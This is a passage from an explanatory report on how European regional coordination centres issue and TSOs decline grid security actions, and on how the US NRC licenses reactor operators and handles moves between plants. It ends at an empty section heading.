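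The same regulation replaced the guideline's "regional security coordinators" with regional coordination centres (RCCs), which had to start work by July 2022. The five RCCs are Coreso in Brussels, TSCNET in Munich, and one each in Copenhagen, Tallinn and Thessaloniki.

### What the centres calculate

A TSO that studies only its own network can miss an overload that its actions cause in a neighbouring country. TSOs first dealt with this voluntarily. Coreso has run joint security studies since 2009 and TSCNET since 2011, according to their annual report (2026). The guideline then made participation compulsory, on the grounds that a changing electricity market needed formal coordination.

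Most of the centres' work depends on a shared grid model. Each TSO sends a model of its own network, including market results, the lines it expects to have in service, and forecasts of generation and demand. The RCC merges these into one model of the interconnected system.

The RCC checks security by running a contingency analysis on a merged model of the TSOs' networks, much as control rooms do for their own networks. When losing a component would cause an overload, it looks for remedies. In central Europe, TSOs deliver their models for the following day by 18:00. They discuss the results with the RCC in a teleconference at 21:00, and the process usually ends by 22:00. The centres repeat the calculation every hour during the day itself.

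Capacity calculation determines how much electricity traders can exchange between price zones. In the Core region, which stretches from France to Romania, the RCCs use a "flow-based" method. For each critical line or transformer, trade has to satisfy this condition:

PTDF_1 × NP_1 + PTDF_2 × NP_2 + … ≤ RAM

NP is a zone's net position, meaning its exports minus its imports. PTDF, the power transfer distribution factor, is the share of a change in that position that flows through the line. RAM is the remaining available margin, the capacity left on the line for trade. If a zone's PTDF is 0.2, exporting another 500 MW uses up 100 MW of the margin. EU law also requires TSOs to offer traders a minimum share of capacity, in principle 70%, so the RCCs sometimes raise the calculated margin, assuming that TSOs can remedy any overload that results.

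In outage planning, the RCCs check whether maintenance in different places is compatible. They may propose changing a transformer setting, rerouting power or cancelling an outage. ACER's *Regional Coordination Centres' (RCC) reporting obligations in 2024* (2025) found that the centres checked these plans only against current limits, not voltage limits. After the system incidents of 2025, the agency particularly emphasised adding voltage checks. Until the centres add them, a TSO may have a sound security reason to reject an outage plan that looks safe in the RCC's calculation.

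### Coordinated actions and recommendations

Under Article 42 of the 2019 regulation (consolidated text, EUR-Lex, 2024), an RCC issues "coordinated actions" on capacity calculation and security analysis, and "recommendations" on its other tasks. The table compares both with the earlier procedure in Article 78 of the guideline.

| | Recommended remedy (guideline, Article 78) | Coordinated action (Article 42) | Recommendation (Article 42) |
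|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Regional security analysis | Capacity calculation and security analysis | Other tasks, including grid models and outage planning |
| TSO's duty | Evaluate it, then decide | Implement it, with one exception | Follow it or justify deviating |
| Grounds for declining | None specified | It would violate operational security limits | None specified |
| Who receives the reasons | The regional body | The RCC and the region's other TSOs | The RCC and the region's other TSOs |

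A transmission system operator may decline a coordinated action if it would breach a security limit, but not because of its cost or because the operator believes it has found a better remedy. The operator can ask for a review, after which the regional coordination centre must confirm or modify the action. The action continues to apply in the meantime, with the same exception for security limits.

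Each TSO defines its own limits under the guideline, which makes the exception broader. But Article 78 requires the TSO to send those limits to the regional body in advance, along with its list of possible failures and available remedies. An RCC with accurate, current data should therefore rarely propose something that breaches those limits. When a TSO refuses on this ground, it is probably because the network has changed since the TSO sent its model, or because someone's data or calculation is wrong.

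A refusal also has consequences that the guideline did not provide for. The TSO must report detailed reasons "without undue delay". The RCC must then assess how the decision affects the other TSOs in the region and may propose a different set of actions.

Article 78 of the guideline requires the regional body to explain the rationale for each remedy it recommends, whereas Article 42 of the 2019 regulation does not. The regulation obliges RCCs to give TSOs the information they need to implement a proposal, but that need not include the RCC's reasons for choosing it. The guideline's requirement probably still applies to security analysis, because the regulation requires RCCs to perform that task using methods developed under the guideline. The two texts conflict on whether a TSO may refuse, and the regulation should prevail because it is legislation by the European Parliament and Council, while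 the guideline is a Commission measure.

### One refusal, step by step

Suppose an RCC is studying the next afternoon for two neighbouring TSOs, East and West. It finds that if one line failed, a second line near the border would carry 1,080 MW, 80 MW above its limit. (The numbers are invented.)

The RCC's software looks for the cheapest effective remedy. It proposes that a power plant in East produce 400 MW less and one in West 400 MW more. This would reduce the flow on the overloaded line by a quarter of that amount, or 100 MW, to 980 MW. The West plant costs €50 more per megawatt-hour to run, so the change would cost €20,000 an hour.

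West checks the proposal against the latest state of its own network. One of its lines has failed since it sent its model to the RCC, so another internal line, with a limit of 950 MW, could now have to carry 850 MW after the next failure. About 30% of the plant's additional output would flow through this line, adding 120 MW for a total of 970 MW. The proposal would therefore protect the border line but breach a limit inside West.

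West may decline. It tells the RCC and the other TSOs in the region which line is affected, what the limit is, what flow it calculated and what changed after it sent the model. The RCC checks how the refusal affects the other TSOs and finds that the border line is still at risk.

The RCC then looks for an alternative. Raising the same plant's output by only 300 MW would bring West's internal line to 940 MW, which is safe, but leave the border line 5 MW over its limit. So the RCC adds 100 MW from a second plant in West that does not affect the internal line. This reduces the flow on the border line by 20 MW, to 985 MW. The second plant costs €80 per megawatt-hour, which brings the cost of the new plan to €23,000 an hour. Because the new plan causes no breach, West must implement it even though it is more expensive.

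If West's only objection to the first proposal had been the €20,000, it would have had to go ahead. Under Article 78 alone, it could have declined and explained that the price was too high. Article 42 leaves open whether West should have carried out the safe part of the original proposal, about 330 MW. Conditions can also change after a TSO agrees to a remedy. Article 78 requires the TSO to apply it only if it is compatible with real-time conditions, so the final check comes shortly before the remedy is applied.

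### How often do TSOs decline?

Neither ACER's review nor the report by Coreso and TSCNET gives an overall count of refusals. Grid companies have had almost no coordinated actions to refuse. Coreso and TSCNET issued none in 2025 for capacity calculation in the Core region or in Italy North, which covers Italy's northern borders. According to ACER, none of the five centres reported issuing one for security analysis in 2024.

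In central Europe, this is because the security analysis that the guideline requires isn't running yet. The Core region was due to have it fully in place by mid-2025, but ACER now expects 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. Coreso and TSCNET paused their joint software programme after it ran into difficulties, and had no confirmed timeline as of their June 2026 report. The older voluntary process continues. TSOs can raise objections during its evening teleconference, but the annual report does not include a count of them.

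The best available evidence concerns capacity. After an RCC calculates how much power can cross a border, TSOs check the result and may reduce it. The table shows how often they did not reduce the day-ahead figure. The centres' definitions differ slightly, so small differences between their figures mean little.

| Region or border | Year | Calculations without a TSO reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Greece–Italy region | 2024 | 99.99% |
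| South-west Europe | 2024 | 91.35% |
| Greece–Bulgaria | 2024 | 82.3% |
| Bulgaria–Romania | 2024 | 59.4% |
| Italy North | 2024 | 57.0% |
| Italy North | 2025 | 19.3% |

The 2025 figure for Italy North probably overstates how often TSOs disagreed. Coreso and TSCNET explain that some TSOs sent back values equal to the original ones, which the reporting system counted as reductions. There were also real disagreements. When the calculation gave a very low capacity, the process replaced it with a higher minimum, and TSOs often judged that this minimum did not reflect the actual risks. Strained grid conditions and major maintenance may also have contributed.

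In the Nordic region, TSOs can adjust the parameters of the calculation by hand. They made 3,059 such adjustments in the last two months of 2024, just after the flow-based method went live there, and Sweden's TSO made 2,255 of them. This shows that TSOs in some regions routinely override figures calculated for them, although doing so is not the same as refusing a coordinated action.

The Nordic RCC and its TSOs agreed on 17 recommendations about planned outages for 2025. The TSOs acted on nine and decided to take no action on five. The RCC does not know what happened to the other three because the TSOs handled them among themselves. Article 46 of the regulation requires RCCs to monitor how far TSOs implement what the centres issue, but ACER found that only some centres track whether TSOs adopt their outage proposals.

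After a blackout in the western Balkans in June 2024, the regional coordination centres that investigated it recommended that grid companies update their grid models at least every four hours. Of the 35 companies concerned, 20 already did. By December 2025, one of the other 15 had declined and given a justification, and several others had started work on the change.

RCCs have had less success with recommendations on how much foreign generating capacity may take part in a country's capacity market, a scheme that pays power plants to be available. Belgium, France and Poland adopted none of the figures recommended in 2025. The French TSO argued that the underlying European study did not properly represent France's dependence on nuclear plants and its sensitivity to cold weather. The Polish TSO passed the recommendation on rather than declining it, but the energy ministry used different values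 because national law defines the borders differently.

### Should the centres have more power?

The RCCs' powers were controversial from the start. *Regional Coordination Centre (RCC)*, an online guide to the legislation, calls the provisions "contentious" and notes that the EU created RCCs instead of the regional operational centres (ROCs) proposed earlier. The 2019 regulation also lets the countries in a region jointly extend their RCC's power to issue coordinated actions to any of its other tasks, such as outage planning, if one of them or the Commission proposes it.

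The main argument for giving RCCs stronger powers is that a TSO pays for some measures that benefit its neighbours. Paying for redispatch at home may prevent an overload abroad, and reducing cross-border capacity may make a TSO's work easier while raising prices for customers in another country. An RCC sees the whole region, and the law requires it to act independently of national interests and those of the TSOs. Supporters can also point out that the current exception relies on limits that the TSOs set themselves.

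The first argument against binding orders is that Article 35 leaves TSOs responsible for a secure electricity system, and a TSO could reasonably object to answering for the results of an order it could not refuse. The RCCs also depend on the TSOs for nearly all their data. In 2025, the new standard-format grid models were still not good enough for regional operations in central Europe, though by December the centres had reached their target for publishing day-ahead models on time. Some TSOs do not trust the voltage results from the existing models enough to plan voltage measures ahead of real time, and the Balkan investigators asked them to measure the accuracy of those results.

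The centres' own systems fail too. In Italy North, Coreso could not provide a calculated day-ahead result for 15.7% of periods in 2025. IT problems on the RCC side accounted for 9.4 percentage points of this, and missing or invalid data from TSOs for another 3.9. TSOs still received a capacity figure every time through fallback procedures, but these failures are a good reason to keep someone in the process who can reject a bad result.

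Giving the RCCs wider powers now would be premature, since they have barely used the ones they have. Similarly, ACER wants the centres to finish implementing their tasks, issue coordinated actions and recommendations, and record what TSOs do with them. That record would show whether TSOs usually decline for good technical reasons or to avoid costs. If cost were the usual reason, the case for extending coordinated actions to outage planning would be much stronger.

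An RCC's independence may matter as much as its legal power, because an RCC with more formal authority would still depend on the companies it was directing. The TSOs own Coreso and TSCNET, and under the regulation TSO representatives make up each RCC's management board. The board is not allowed to interfere in day-to-day work, but it approves the budget and the organisational structure.

### How the centres certify their own staff

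ACER Decision 07/2022 set common rules for the people who perform the RCCs' calculations, in the *Regional Coordination Centre Training and Certification of Staff Methodology* (2022). These rules closely follow the guideline's rules for TSO staff. Each RCC assesses and certifies its own operators, for up to five years at a time. The certification process does not have to follow any national or international standard.

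Before an RCC starts a new task, it must train and certify enough operators to perform it, without the grace period that NERC allows. But a new tool might not count as a new task under either these rules or NERC's standard. An RCC that replaced its software for selecting remedies would have to update its training material as soon as possible, but might not have to recertify its operators.

All five centres share training material and assessment requirements for processes that cover the whole of Europe. Each centre's training coordinators must also form a working group with those of the TSOs in its region to define common modules. This training could help grid operators give more useful reasons for declining a proposal by teaching them what the regional model leaves out. It could also help RCC operators make more practical proposals by teaching them how a control room works.

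The centres had until May 2026 to certify enough staff for the main tasks already in operation. At the end of 2024, TSCNET had issued all the certificates it needed, and Coreso had issued 67% of those it needed. The Baltic centre had certified 80% of its operators, the south-east European centre 75% and the Nordic centre 65%. A year later, Coreso and TSCNET had both reached at least 99%.

The centres also publish some pass rates. In 2024, 87.5% of first attempts at TSCNET and about 83% at Coreso were successful, while 64% of Baltic operators passed. These figures don't establish which centre's assessment is hardest, but they suggest that passing is not a formality.

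### The duty to explain

The rules for RCCs imply that a responsible company should check advice calculated elsewhere and sometimes reject it, but not ignore it. In the example, because West explains its decision instead of only refusing, the RCC can correct its model and find a safe alternative within the same planning process, and the other TSOs know that the border line still needs attention.

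Explanations also help in the longer term. The French and Belgian objections to the recommended capacity figures identify specific weaknesses in the European study, which its designers can fix or dispute. But the Nordic RCC can't learn from the three outage recommendations mentioned above, because it never heard their outcome.

One drawback of the duty is that it applies only to refusals. A TSO that finds a problem with a proposal must document it and send it to the whole region, while one that accepts a proposal without checking it carefully has nothing to write. This could encourage staff to accept doubtful advice when the planning deadline is close. A short record of the checks behind each acceptance would reduce that imbalance, and would matter even more if software produced far more proposals than people could examine closely.

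## How does the NRC license reactor operators?

American nuclear companies train their own control room staff, much as European TSOs do, but the NRC decides who receives a licence. Each candidate must pass a written examination and a practical operating test. The rules, in Part 55 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover the whole process from the first application to renewal (eCFR, *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, 2026).

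### From trainee to applicant

The company that will employ a candidate must ask the NRC in writing to hold the examination, certify that the candidate has completed the training, and confirm that it needs another operator. When the NRC introduced the current rules in 1987, several companies complained that it had not defined "need". The NRC answered that it only wanted managers to consider the question before applying.

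A physician then examines the candidate, and the company certifies the result to the NRC. The exam is meant to keep people away from the controls if their health could cause an error that endangers the public. The NRC can attach conditions to a licence, such as wearing glasses or a hearing aid. Before 1987 companies sent the NRC detailed medical histories, but now they normally send a short certificate and keep the records themselves.

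Most candidates come through a training programme that follows what the NRC calls a "systems approach to training". The company analyses the job and writes learning objectives that describe what a trained person should be able to do. It designs the training around those objectives, tests whether trainees have mastered them, and revises the programme after seeing how its graduates perform at work. One objective might be to recognise that a control rod has accidentally dropped into the core and steady the reactor using the correct procedure. NERC's training standard follows similar steps, but in the nuclear system the learning objectives also help determine what the licensing examination covers.

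The candidate must also have carried out at least five significant control manipulations that affect reactivity or power level. They can do this on the reactor itself or on a plant-referenced simulator, which reproduces one particular plant's control room and behaviour. The options include:

- starting up or shutting down the reactor
- changing the amount of boron, which absorbs neutrons, in the cooling water
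- changing power by at least 10% with the control rods in manual
- handling the failure of an automatic system that controls reactivity.

If the company uses a simulator, the simulator's model must match the reactor's most recent fuel load, because new fuel changes how the core responds. Completing five manipulations shows only that the candidate has handled the controls, so the NRC also tests whether they can do it well.

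### The written examination and the operating test

The written examination samples from 14 subjects, where they apply to the plant. They include reactor physics, the cooling systems, radiation safety, and normal and emergency procedures. One subject is the design of the control and safety systems, including their "failure modes, and automatic and manual features". The examination for a senior operator's licence adds seven subjects, such as the reasons behind the plant's operating limits and how to choose the right procedure in an emergency.

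The NRC has recently moved its questions on generic fundamentals, the theory that applies at every plant, into this plant-specific examination, according to NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026). Those questions are the closest nuclear equivalent to NERC's common examination, but candidates now answer them alongside questions about one plant.

The operating test has two parts. In the first, a walkthrough of the plant, the candidate demonstrates or describes tasks for the examiner, such as using a radiation monitor. In the second, normally held on the simulator, the candidate must interpret alarms and instruments, work the controls in normal and abnormal conditions, and keep the reactor cooled. The examiner tests a sample of the 13 abilities listed in the rules. The last on the list is working within the control room team in a way that follows the company's procedures and stays within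 the plant's licence.

A candidate must pass the written examination and the operating test. Of the three systems, only the NRC's requires someone from outside the company to judge how the candidate handles a simulated fault.

That judgement is reliable only if the simulator behaves like the real plant. The company has to test the simulator's performance throughout its life, correct any differences from the plant (a larger job after a digital upgrade) and report uncorrected test failures to the NRC. When the NRC adopted the 1987 rules, it warned that a simulator that responded incorrectly to a malfunction could give operators "misleading or negative training".

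### Who writes the questions?

The company that runs a nuclear plant may draft, supervise and mark the written examination for its operators. It may also draft the operating test, but the NRC conducts and marks that test. The NRC must approve both drafts before anyone uses them. It judges them against NUREG-1021, its published standards for operator examinations, using the edition in force six months before the examination date. A company can ask the NRC to write both instead, and the NRC can insist on doing so.

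This division of work lets the plant's trainers use their local knowledge, while the NRC's review limits how much easier they can make the test for their own trainees. A regulator could do the same in Europe by letting each TSO write questions about its own network, then checking the drafts against a common standard.

The larger risk is that candidates learn the questions in advance. Companies must have security procedures for their examinations. Under the rules, someone compromises an examination if their actions would have made it unfair, even if they meant no harm and a colleague noticed in time.

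A candidate who fails may apply again after two months. The company must describe the extra training it gave and certify that the candidate is ready. After a second failure the wait is six months, and after each later one it is two years. The NRC may excuse a candidate from repeating a part they have already passed. It also says it now bases its grading of mistakes in the operating test more closely on their importance for safety.

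### Keeping the licence

Passing brings a series of continuing duties for the operator and the company.

| Duty | Requirement at a power reactor |
|---|---|
| Staying active | At least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per calendar quarter |
| Returning after inactivity | At least 40 hours on shift under a licensed colleague |
| Operating test | Every year |
| Requalification programme | Cycles of at most 24 months, one after another, with a comprehensive written examination |
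| Medical examination | Every two years |
| Renewal | The licence expires after six years |

The minimum is 56 or 60 hours a quarter. The operator has to fill a position that requires a licence and be responsible for its duties, so watching a colleague does not count. An operator who works fewer shifts, perhaps after moving to a training job, keeps the licence as long as they complete requalification. They cannot take a shift again until they have done the 40 supervised hours, which must include a complete plant tour and shift handovers. Neither NERC nor the European guideline sets a comparable minimum.

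Requalification concentrates on events that operators rarely see. The standard programme lists 27 manipulations and faults, though some may not apply to a given plant's design. Operators practise 12 every year, including a loss of cooling water, a loss of electrical power and large manual changes in power. They cover the other 15 over two years, including control rods that will not move, failed nuclear instruments and the malfunction of an automatic system that affects reactivity. A company may replace the standard programme with one based on its own job analysis if the NRC approves.

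Over a six-year licence, a reactor operator takes about six operating tests and at least three comprehensive written examinations. A grid operator in Europe or North America may go six years without being retested.

However, the company gives most of these later tests. The NRC approves the programme, can ask for copies of the tests and may examine operators itself, but it normally accepts the company's certificate that they have passed. When a licence is renewed, the company also vouches for the operator's competence and reports roughly how many hours they have operated the plant, and the NRC checks its own records for violations and reprimands. The NRC examines operators most directly at the start of their careers, and after that the system depends heavily on how well it supervises the employer.

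The NRC can suspend or revoke an operator's licence for conduct that endangers safe operation, and it can seek a civil penalty against the operator in court. Wilfully breaking the rules can be a crime. The licence covers only the facility named on it and ends early if the operator leaves the company.

### Three Mile Island and the 1987 rules

The licensing regime took much of its present form after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve at the plant's second reactor stuck open and let cooling water escape. The protection system shut down the chain reaction and the emergency pumps started automatically, but operators misread the instruments, thought the system held too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Overriding the working equipment made the accident much worse, and part of the core melted.

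The accident exposed a weakness in operators' training that a written examination alone was unlikely to reveal. They needed somewhere to practise recognising an unfamiliar fault while many alarms sounded at once. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress told the NRC to set requirements for simulator training, operating tests on simulators and the NRC's own part in requalification examinations. The NRC published a proposal in November 1984, received comments from 88 respondents and issued the final rule in March 1987 (Federal Register, 1987).

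Licences used to last two years. The NRC proposed extending them to five years to reduce paperwork, then settled on six so that renewals would line up with the medical examination operators take every two years. The shift requirement replaced a vaguer condition that operators be "actively and extensively engaged" in their work, which had confused many commenters. The NRC wanted to stop anyone without current knowledge of the plant from going on shift.

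Commissioners disagreed about whether the rule should require every plant to have its own simulator. The majority allowed alternatives, such as combining a simpler simulator with demonstrations on the real plant, but did not want anyone to cause a dangerous fault on a working reactor for a test. Commissioner Asselstine thought the majority had weakened the rule. He argued that operators learn far more by working the controls and watching the simulated plant respond than by memorising emergency procedures. Commissioner Bernthal also wanted plant-specific simulators at all but a few small plants, because the technology had become cheaper and better.

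The other disagreement was about who should retest operators. The 1987 rule required every operator to pass an examination given by the NRC at least once in each six-year licence. Bernthal called this too inflexible and wanted the NRC to relax it for companies that had shown they could run good examinations, so that examiners could focus on companies with weaker programmes. The NRC dropped the requirement in 1994, so companies now give most requalification tests. Bernthal's approach uses examiners more efficiently, but it relies on the NRC to notice when a previously good programme declines.

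The NRC acknowledged in the Federal Register notice that its cost-benefit analysis lacked extensive data on how much the new process would improve operators' performance. The case for the rules rested on the lessons of a serious accident and a plausible account of how people learn to handle emergencies. Both are good reasons, but neither establishes that seven shifts a quarter are better than five, or that annual tests prevent more errors than tests every two years.

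### Fixed crews and approved staffing plans

Section 50.54(m) of the NRC's regulations sets the minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. A site with one operating reactor needs at least two senior operators and two reactor operators. A site running two reactors from one control room needs at least two senior operators and three reactor operators. Whenever a reactor is operating, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls.

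Under these minimums, a plant that rotates five crews needs at least 20 licensed people for a single reactor, before allowing for illness or departures. The rule is easy to inspect because anyone can count the people in the room. But the minimums are based on how many reactors and control rooms a site has, not on how much the reactors rely on their operators. The table in the rule also stops at three reactors, so it does not suit a site with many small ones.

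In March 2026, the NRC adopted *Part 53—Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (eCFR, 2026), which companies building new plants may follow instead of the older rules. Part 53 replaces the fixed table with a staffing plan that the NRC approves for each plant. It also creates a new role, the "generally licensed reactor operator", for "self-reliant mitigation facilities", which are plants whose safety does not depend on operator action.

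A general licence is permission that a regulation gives to everyone who meets its conditions. The operator still works under a federal licence, but the NRC does not examine or license each person individually. The company trains and tests its operators under an NRC-approved programme. In practice this is closer to the European system for grid operators, with the important difference that the NRC approves the programme first.

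Whether a plant qualifies depends on its safety analysis. Part 53 defines an "event sequence" as an initial fault followed by the successes or failures of equipment and operators, up to a final outcome such as a release of radioactive material. Suppose the pumps that cool a small reactor stop. In a conventional plant, the analysis may rely on an operator to start another system. In a self-reliant design, the coolant might keep circulating because hot coolant rises and cool coolant sinks, removing the heat without pumps or operator action. The company can use generally licensed operators if it shows that the plant meets the safety limits without human help in every event sequence.

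The argument for this approach is that the NRC examines individuals mainly because the public depends on what they do in an emergency. If a plant stays safe with no one in the control room, an elaborate test of emergency skills adds cost but little protection. Part 55 already makes some allowance for lower hazards. Operators at research reactors keep their active status by performing operator duties for four hours a quarter, and need only six supervised hours to regain it.

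Three Mile Island is a reason for caution, because the operators there did harm by intervening. A plant that needs no help from its operators could still be vulnerable to their mistakes, so the safety analysis has to consider wrong actions as well as failures to act. The analysis must also be right about the physics and the equipment. Part 53 requires defence in depth, which means independent layers of protection, so that safety never depends on a single layer. A company that relies less on its operators needs other layers strong enough to compensate.

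Staffing attracted a lot of attention while the NRC was writing Part 53. The agency received 152 submissions containing 915 comments on the rule, according to NRC (2026). Its replies on staffing, training and the design of work for people take up about 30 pages, more than those under any other heading.

### Further changes proposed in 2026

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole (Executive Order 14300). The agency has since proposed several overlapping sets of changes, two of which deal directly with operators.

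In September 2026 the NRC issued the proposal that matters most for existing plants. It would "add flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff", according to the NRC's summary in *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). In February the NRC had expected to publish its revision of Part 55 in April, so the proposal came about five months late. "Flexibility" could mean anything from simpler paperwork, which would leave the present system largely intact, to fewer tests. Cutting practical tests would remove the feature that most clearly separates NRC licensing from grid certification.

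The other proposal concerns microreactors, which produce from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts. In May, the NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) set out a new Part 57, with its own chapter on operator licensing and human factors. The NRC expects these reactors to be simple to operate and wants to license them quickly and in large numbers. It took parts of the framework from its rules for research reactors and from Part 53. The executive order set a deadline of 23 November 2026 for the final version.

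A third and much larger proposal, the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, was published in July and covers construction, emergency planning, fuel and the length of plant licences, among other subjects. It would not change Part 55, and none of its main provisions changes how operators qualify or how many must be on shift. The NRC expected to issue the final rule in December, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026).

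As of 28 October, the NRC's first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order had only just become final, according to *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026). The rule lets applicants use test data from government demonstration reactors and does not affect operators. Staff at existing plants were then still working under the Part 55 requirements described above, and Part 53 was the only one of the new frameworks that a company could choose.

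## What happens to an operator's qualification on moving to another control room?

A North American grid operator who changes employer keeps the NERC certificate, while a European grid operator needs a new certificate from the new company. An American reactor operator loses the licence on leaving and has to apply for another. All of them must learn the new control room, and the regimes differ mainly in who checks that they have.

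### One resignation under each regime

Suppose an operator with ten years' experience resigns in March and joins another company in April, with two years left on their certificate or licence.

In North America, a grid operator with the right type of certificate satisfies NERC's staffing rule from the first day in a new control room. Someone who holds only the Transmission Operator certificate could not work at a balancing desk, and a job in PJM's area may also require PJM's own certification. Training hours earned in the old job still count towards renewing the certificate.

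NERC's *Reliability Standard PER-005-2* requires each company to train "its System Operators", so training at the old company, however good, does not meet the new employer's obligation. The new employer must also repeat the task checks, though NERC sets no separate deadline for new recruits. A careful employer will keep the newcomer beside a colleague for weeks or months, although the certificate would allow a shorter period.

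In Europe, an operator's old certificate has no formal value at the new TSO. The European Commission's guideline requires a representative of "his or her TSO" to certify the operator for the tasks concerned. After a move, that is the new TSO, and the guideline has no procedure for recognising another company's certificate. The new TSO's training coordinator may shorten the course for an experienced recruit, but the recruit must still pass a formal assessment before working unsupervised.

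The new TSO may also know little about the operator's past performance. The old TSO has to keep training records only while it employs the operator, and the guideline gives only the regulator a right to request the examination records. The new TSO therefore has to rely on whatever the operator or the old TSO chooses to provide.

An American reactor operator's licence expires on the day the job ends, even if it has two years left to run. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, nobody can transfer it to another person or plant, so the new employer has to sponsor a fresh application, with a medical examination, evidence of training and five control manipulations on the new reactor or its simulator. Until the new licence arrives, even an operator with a decade of experience may work the controls only as a trainee, with a licensed colleague present.

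Promotion at the same plant is easier because a reactor operator applying for a senior licence can use experience at that facility's controls in place of the five manipulations. An operator who has just arrived from elsewhere does not yet have that experience.

| | NERC certificate | European TSO certificate | NRC licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | NERC | The operator's own TSO | The NRC |
| Scope | Specified types of desk at any company under NERC's staffing standard | Particular tasks at one TSO | One facility, and only the controls named in the licence |
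| Validity | Three years, renewable through training | Up to five years, extendable on the TSO's criteria | Six years, renewable |
| Test of local knowledge | None in the examination; the employer verifies each task | Possible in the TSO's assessment, which need not be practical | Plant-specific written examination and operating test |
| Effect of leaving | Certificate remains valid | New TSO must assess and certify the operator | Licence expires |
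| Who can withdraw it | NERC | The guideline sets no procedure, but the TSO decides who works | The NRC; the employer can also end it by deciding that the operator no longer needs it |

### When the NRC can waive the examination

Section 55.47 of the NRC's rules lets the agency waive any or all of the written examination and operating test for a reactor operator applying to work at a new plant who has had "extensive actual operating experience at a comparable facility" within the previous two years. The NRC must also find that the applicant did the earlier job competently and safely, has learned the new plant's procedures, and is qualified to operate it.

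The old employer can certify the applicant's past performance. Its statement has to describe the applicant's duties, the extent of their responsibility and roughly how many hours they operated the controls. The new employer can certify that the applicant is now qualified at its plant. The NRC may accept both statements as proof but does not have to.

The operator who resigned in March and applied in October would fall well within the two-year limit. Someone who had left the control room for an office job three years earlier would not, however long their career. The rules do not define "comparable" and leave the decision to the NRC. An applicant moving between two reactors of the same make, with similar control rooms, would have a stronger case than one moving from a boiling-water reactor to a pressurized-water reactor.

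A waiver exempts the operator only from the tests in the application. Once licensed, the operator must still take the annual operating test, so the waiver only postpones a practical test at the new plant.

A full waiver still gives up much of what distinguishes NRC licensing from the European arrangement for grid operators. The best evidence that the applicant knows the new plant would come from the new employer, which has a vacancy to fill. The old employer is less likely to be biased in the applicant's favour, but it cannot vouch for the applicant's knowledge of the new plant. A partial waiver makes more sense in most cases. Reactor physics is the same at both plants, so the NRC could excuse an experienced applicant from much of the written examination and keep the simulator test, which would show whether habits from the old control room cause mistakes in the new one.

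The NRC may be about to change these rules. In April, the Health Physics Society, a radiation safety association, listed a planned rule, *Regulatory Enhancements for Reactor Licensing, Decommissioning, and Operational Oversight*, that would amend Part 55 and had a release date of 5 June (HPS, 2026). This is probably the proposal that the NRC issued in September, since the subjects match. gHale's summary doesn't make clear whether the promised flexibility would make waivers easier or let operators move between plants.

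### What portability buys and what it costs

A portable certificate helps a company that loses several operators at once. The company can hire people who already understand how a large grid works and meet the legal minimum, then concentrate on teaching them its own network. Operators benefit too, because they can leave a bad employer without losing their qualification.

NERC's examination also gives operators in neighbouring control rooms the same basic knowledge, which is useful even if nobody changes jobs. Europe could get this benefit without portable certificates if every TSO included some shared questions in its own assessment.

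Portability itself would probably matter less in Europe. Most EU countries have a single TSO, so a grid operator who wants to do the same work for another company usually has to move abroad and speak the language of the local field crews and power stations. A European certificate would not remove that barrier, so it would be most useful in a country like Germany, where four TSOs work in the same language.

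The main drawback of a portable certificate is that it can make a newcomer look more prepared than they are. NERC's examination does not cover the new network, and an operator who performed poorly at the old company may still hold a valid certificate. The new employer's task checks are the main safeguard against both problems.

Site-specific licensing deals with this more directly, but it makes experienced people harder to replace. If a reactor operator resigns from a plant with no spare operators, a crew is short until the company trains and licenses a replacement, even if that person has experience at another plant. Companies can reduce the risk by licensing more people than they need, but they have to keep them all trained and give each one enough shifts to keep their license active.

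Site-specific licensing also gives the employer considerable power over the operator, because the company can end the licence by deciding that the operator no longer needs it, even if they have done nothing wrong. This could make some operators reluctant to challenge a manager. Other NRC rules prohibit retaliation against workers who raise safety concerns, but an operator would still have to show that the company ended the licence in retaliation.

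The balance also depends on how long local knowledge stays current. A nuclear plant's layout and main systems change slowly, so a plant-specific test remains informative for some time. A transmission network changes whenever a line goes out for maintenance, and new solar and wind plants can alter the usual flows within a few years. A grid operator would therefore need to retake a local test fairly often for it to remain informative. A similar problem arises when a company installs an ML model trained on another company's network.

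### Is there evidence that local testing prevents errors?

There is little evidence on how well operators perform after moving to another control room. The most useful evidence would compare the errors of newly arrived operators with those of long-serving colleagues, and then compare plants or grid companies with different rules for newcomers. None of the three regimes requires anyone to publish such figures. Pass rates are not a substitute, because they usually combine experienced recruits with people entering their first control room job.

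The operators at Three Mile Island were licensed for that plant, and the Ohio operators in the 2003 blackout were working on their own company's network. Local experience did not prevent either event, so neither supports the idea that a site-specific qualification is enough.

The Three Mile Island accident supports training operators on a simulator that matches their plant. The presidential commission that investigated it found that the operators had trained on a simulator that could not reproduce a rising water level together with falling pressure. That combination misled them during the accident. A licence for one plant was a weak guarantee that an operator could run it when the training did not represent the plant properly.

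The same accident shows why knowledge also has to move between plants. In September 1977, a similar valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling water. That reactor was at low power and escaped serious damage, but the lesson did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania in time. Experienced people who change plants can bring such lessons with them, but this is an unreliable way to spread safety information, so companies need formal exchanges whether or not operators can move easily.

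Evidence on the cost of non-portable licences is also incomplete. The NRC has estimated that Part 55 paperwork takes 171,299 hours a year across 94 respondents, or about 1,800 hours each, which is close to one full-time job. About 87% of the time goes on reporting to the NRC and the rest on keeping records. But the estimate includes research reactors as well as power plants, and much of the paperwork would remain if licences were portable, because companies would still report on training, medical examinations and renewals. The estimate leaves out the larger cost of retraining an experienced operator and paying colleagues to cover that operator's shifts.

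### One licence for several reactors

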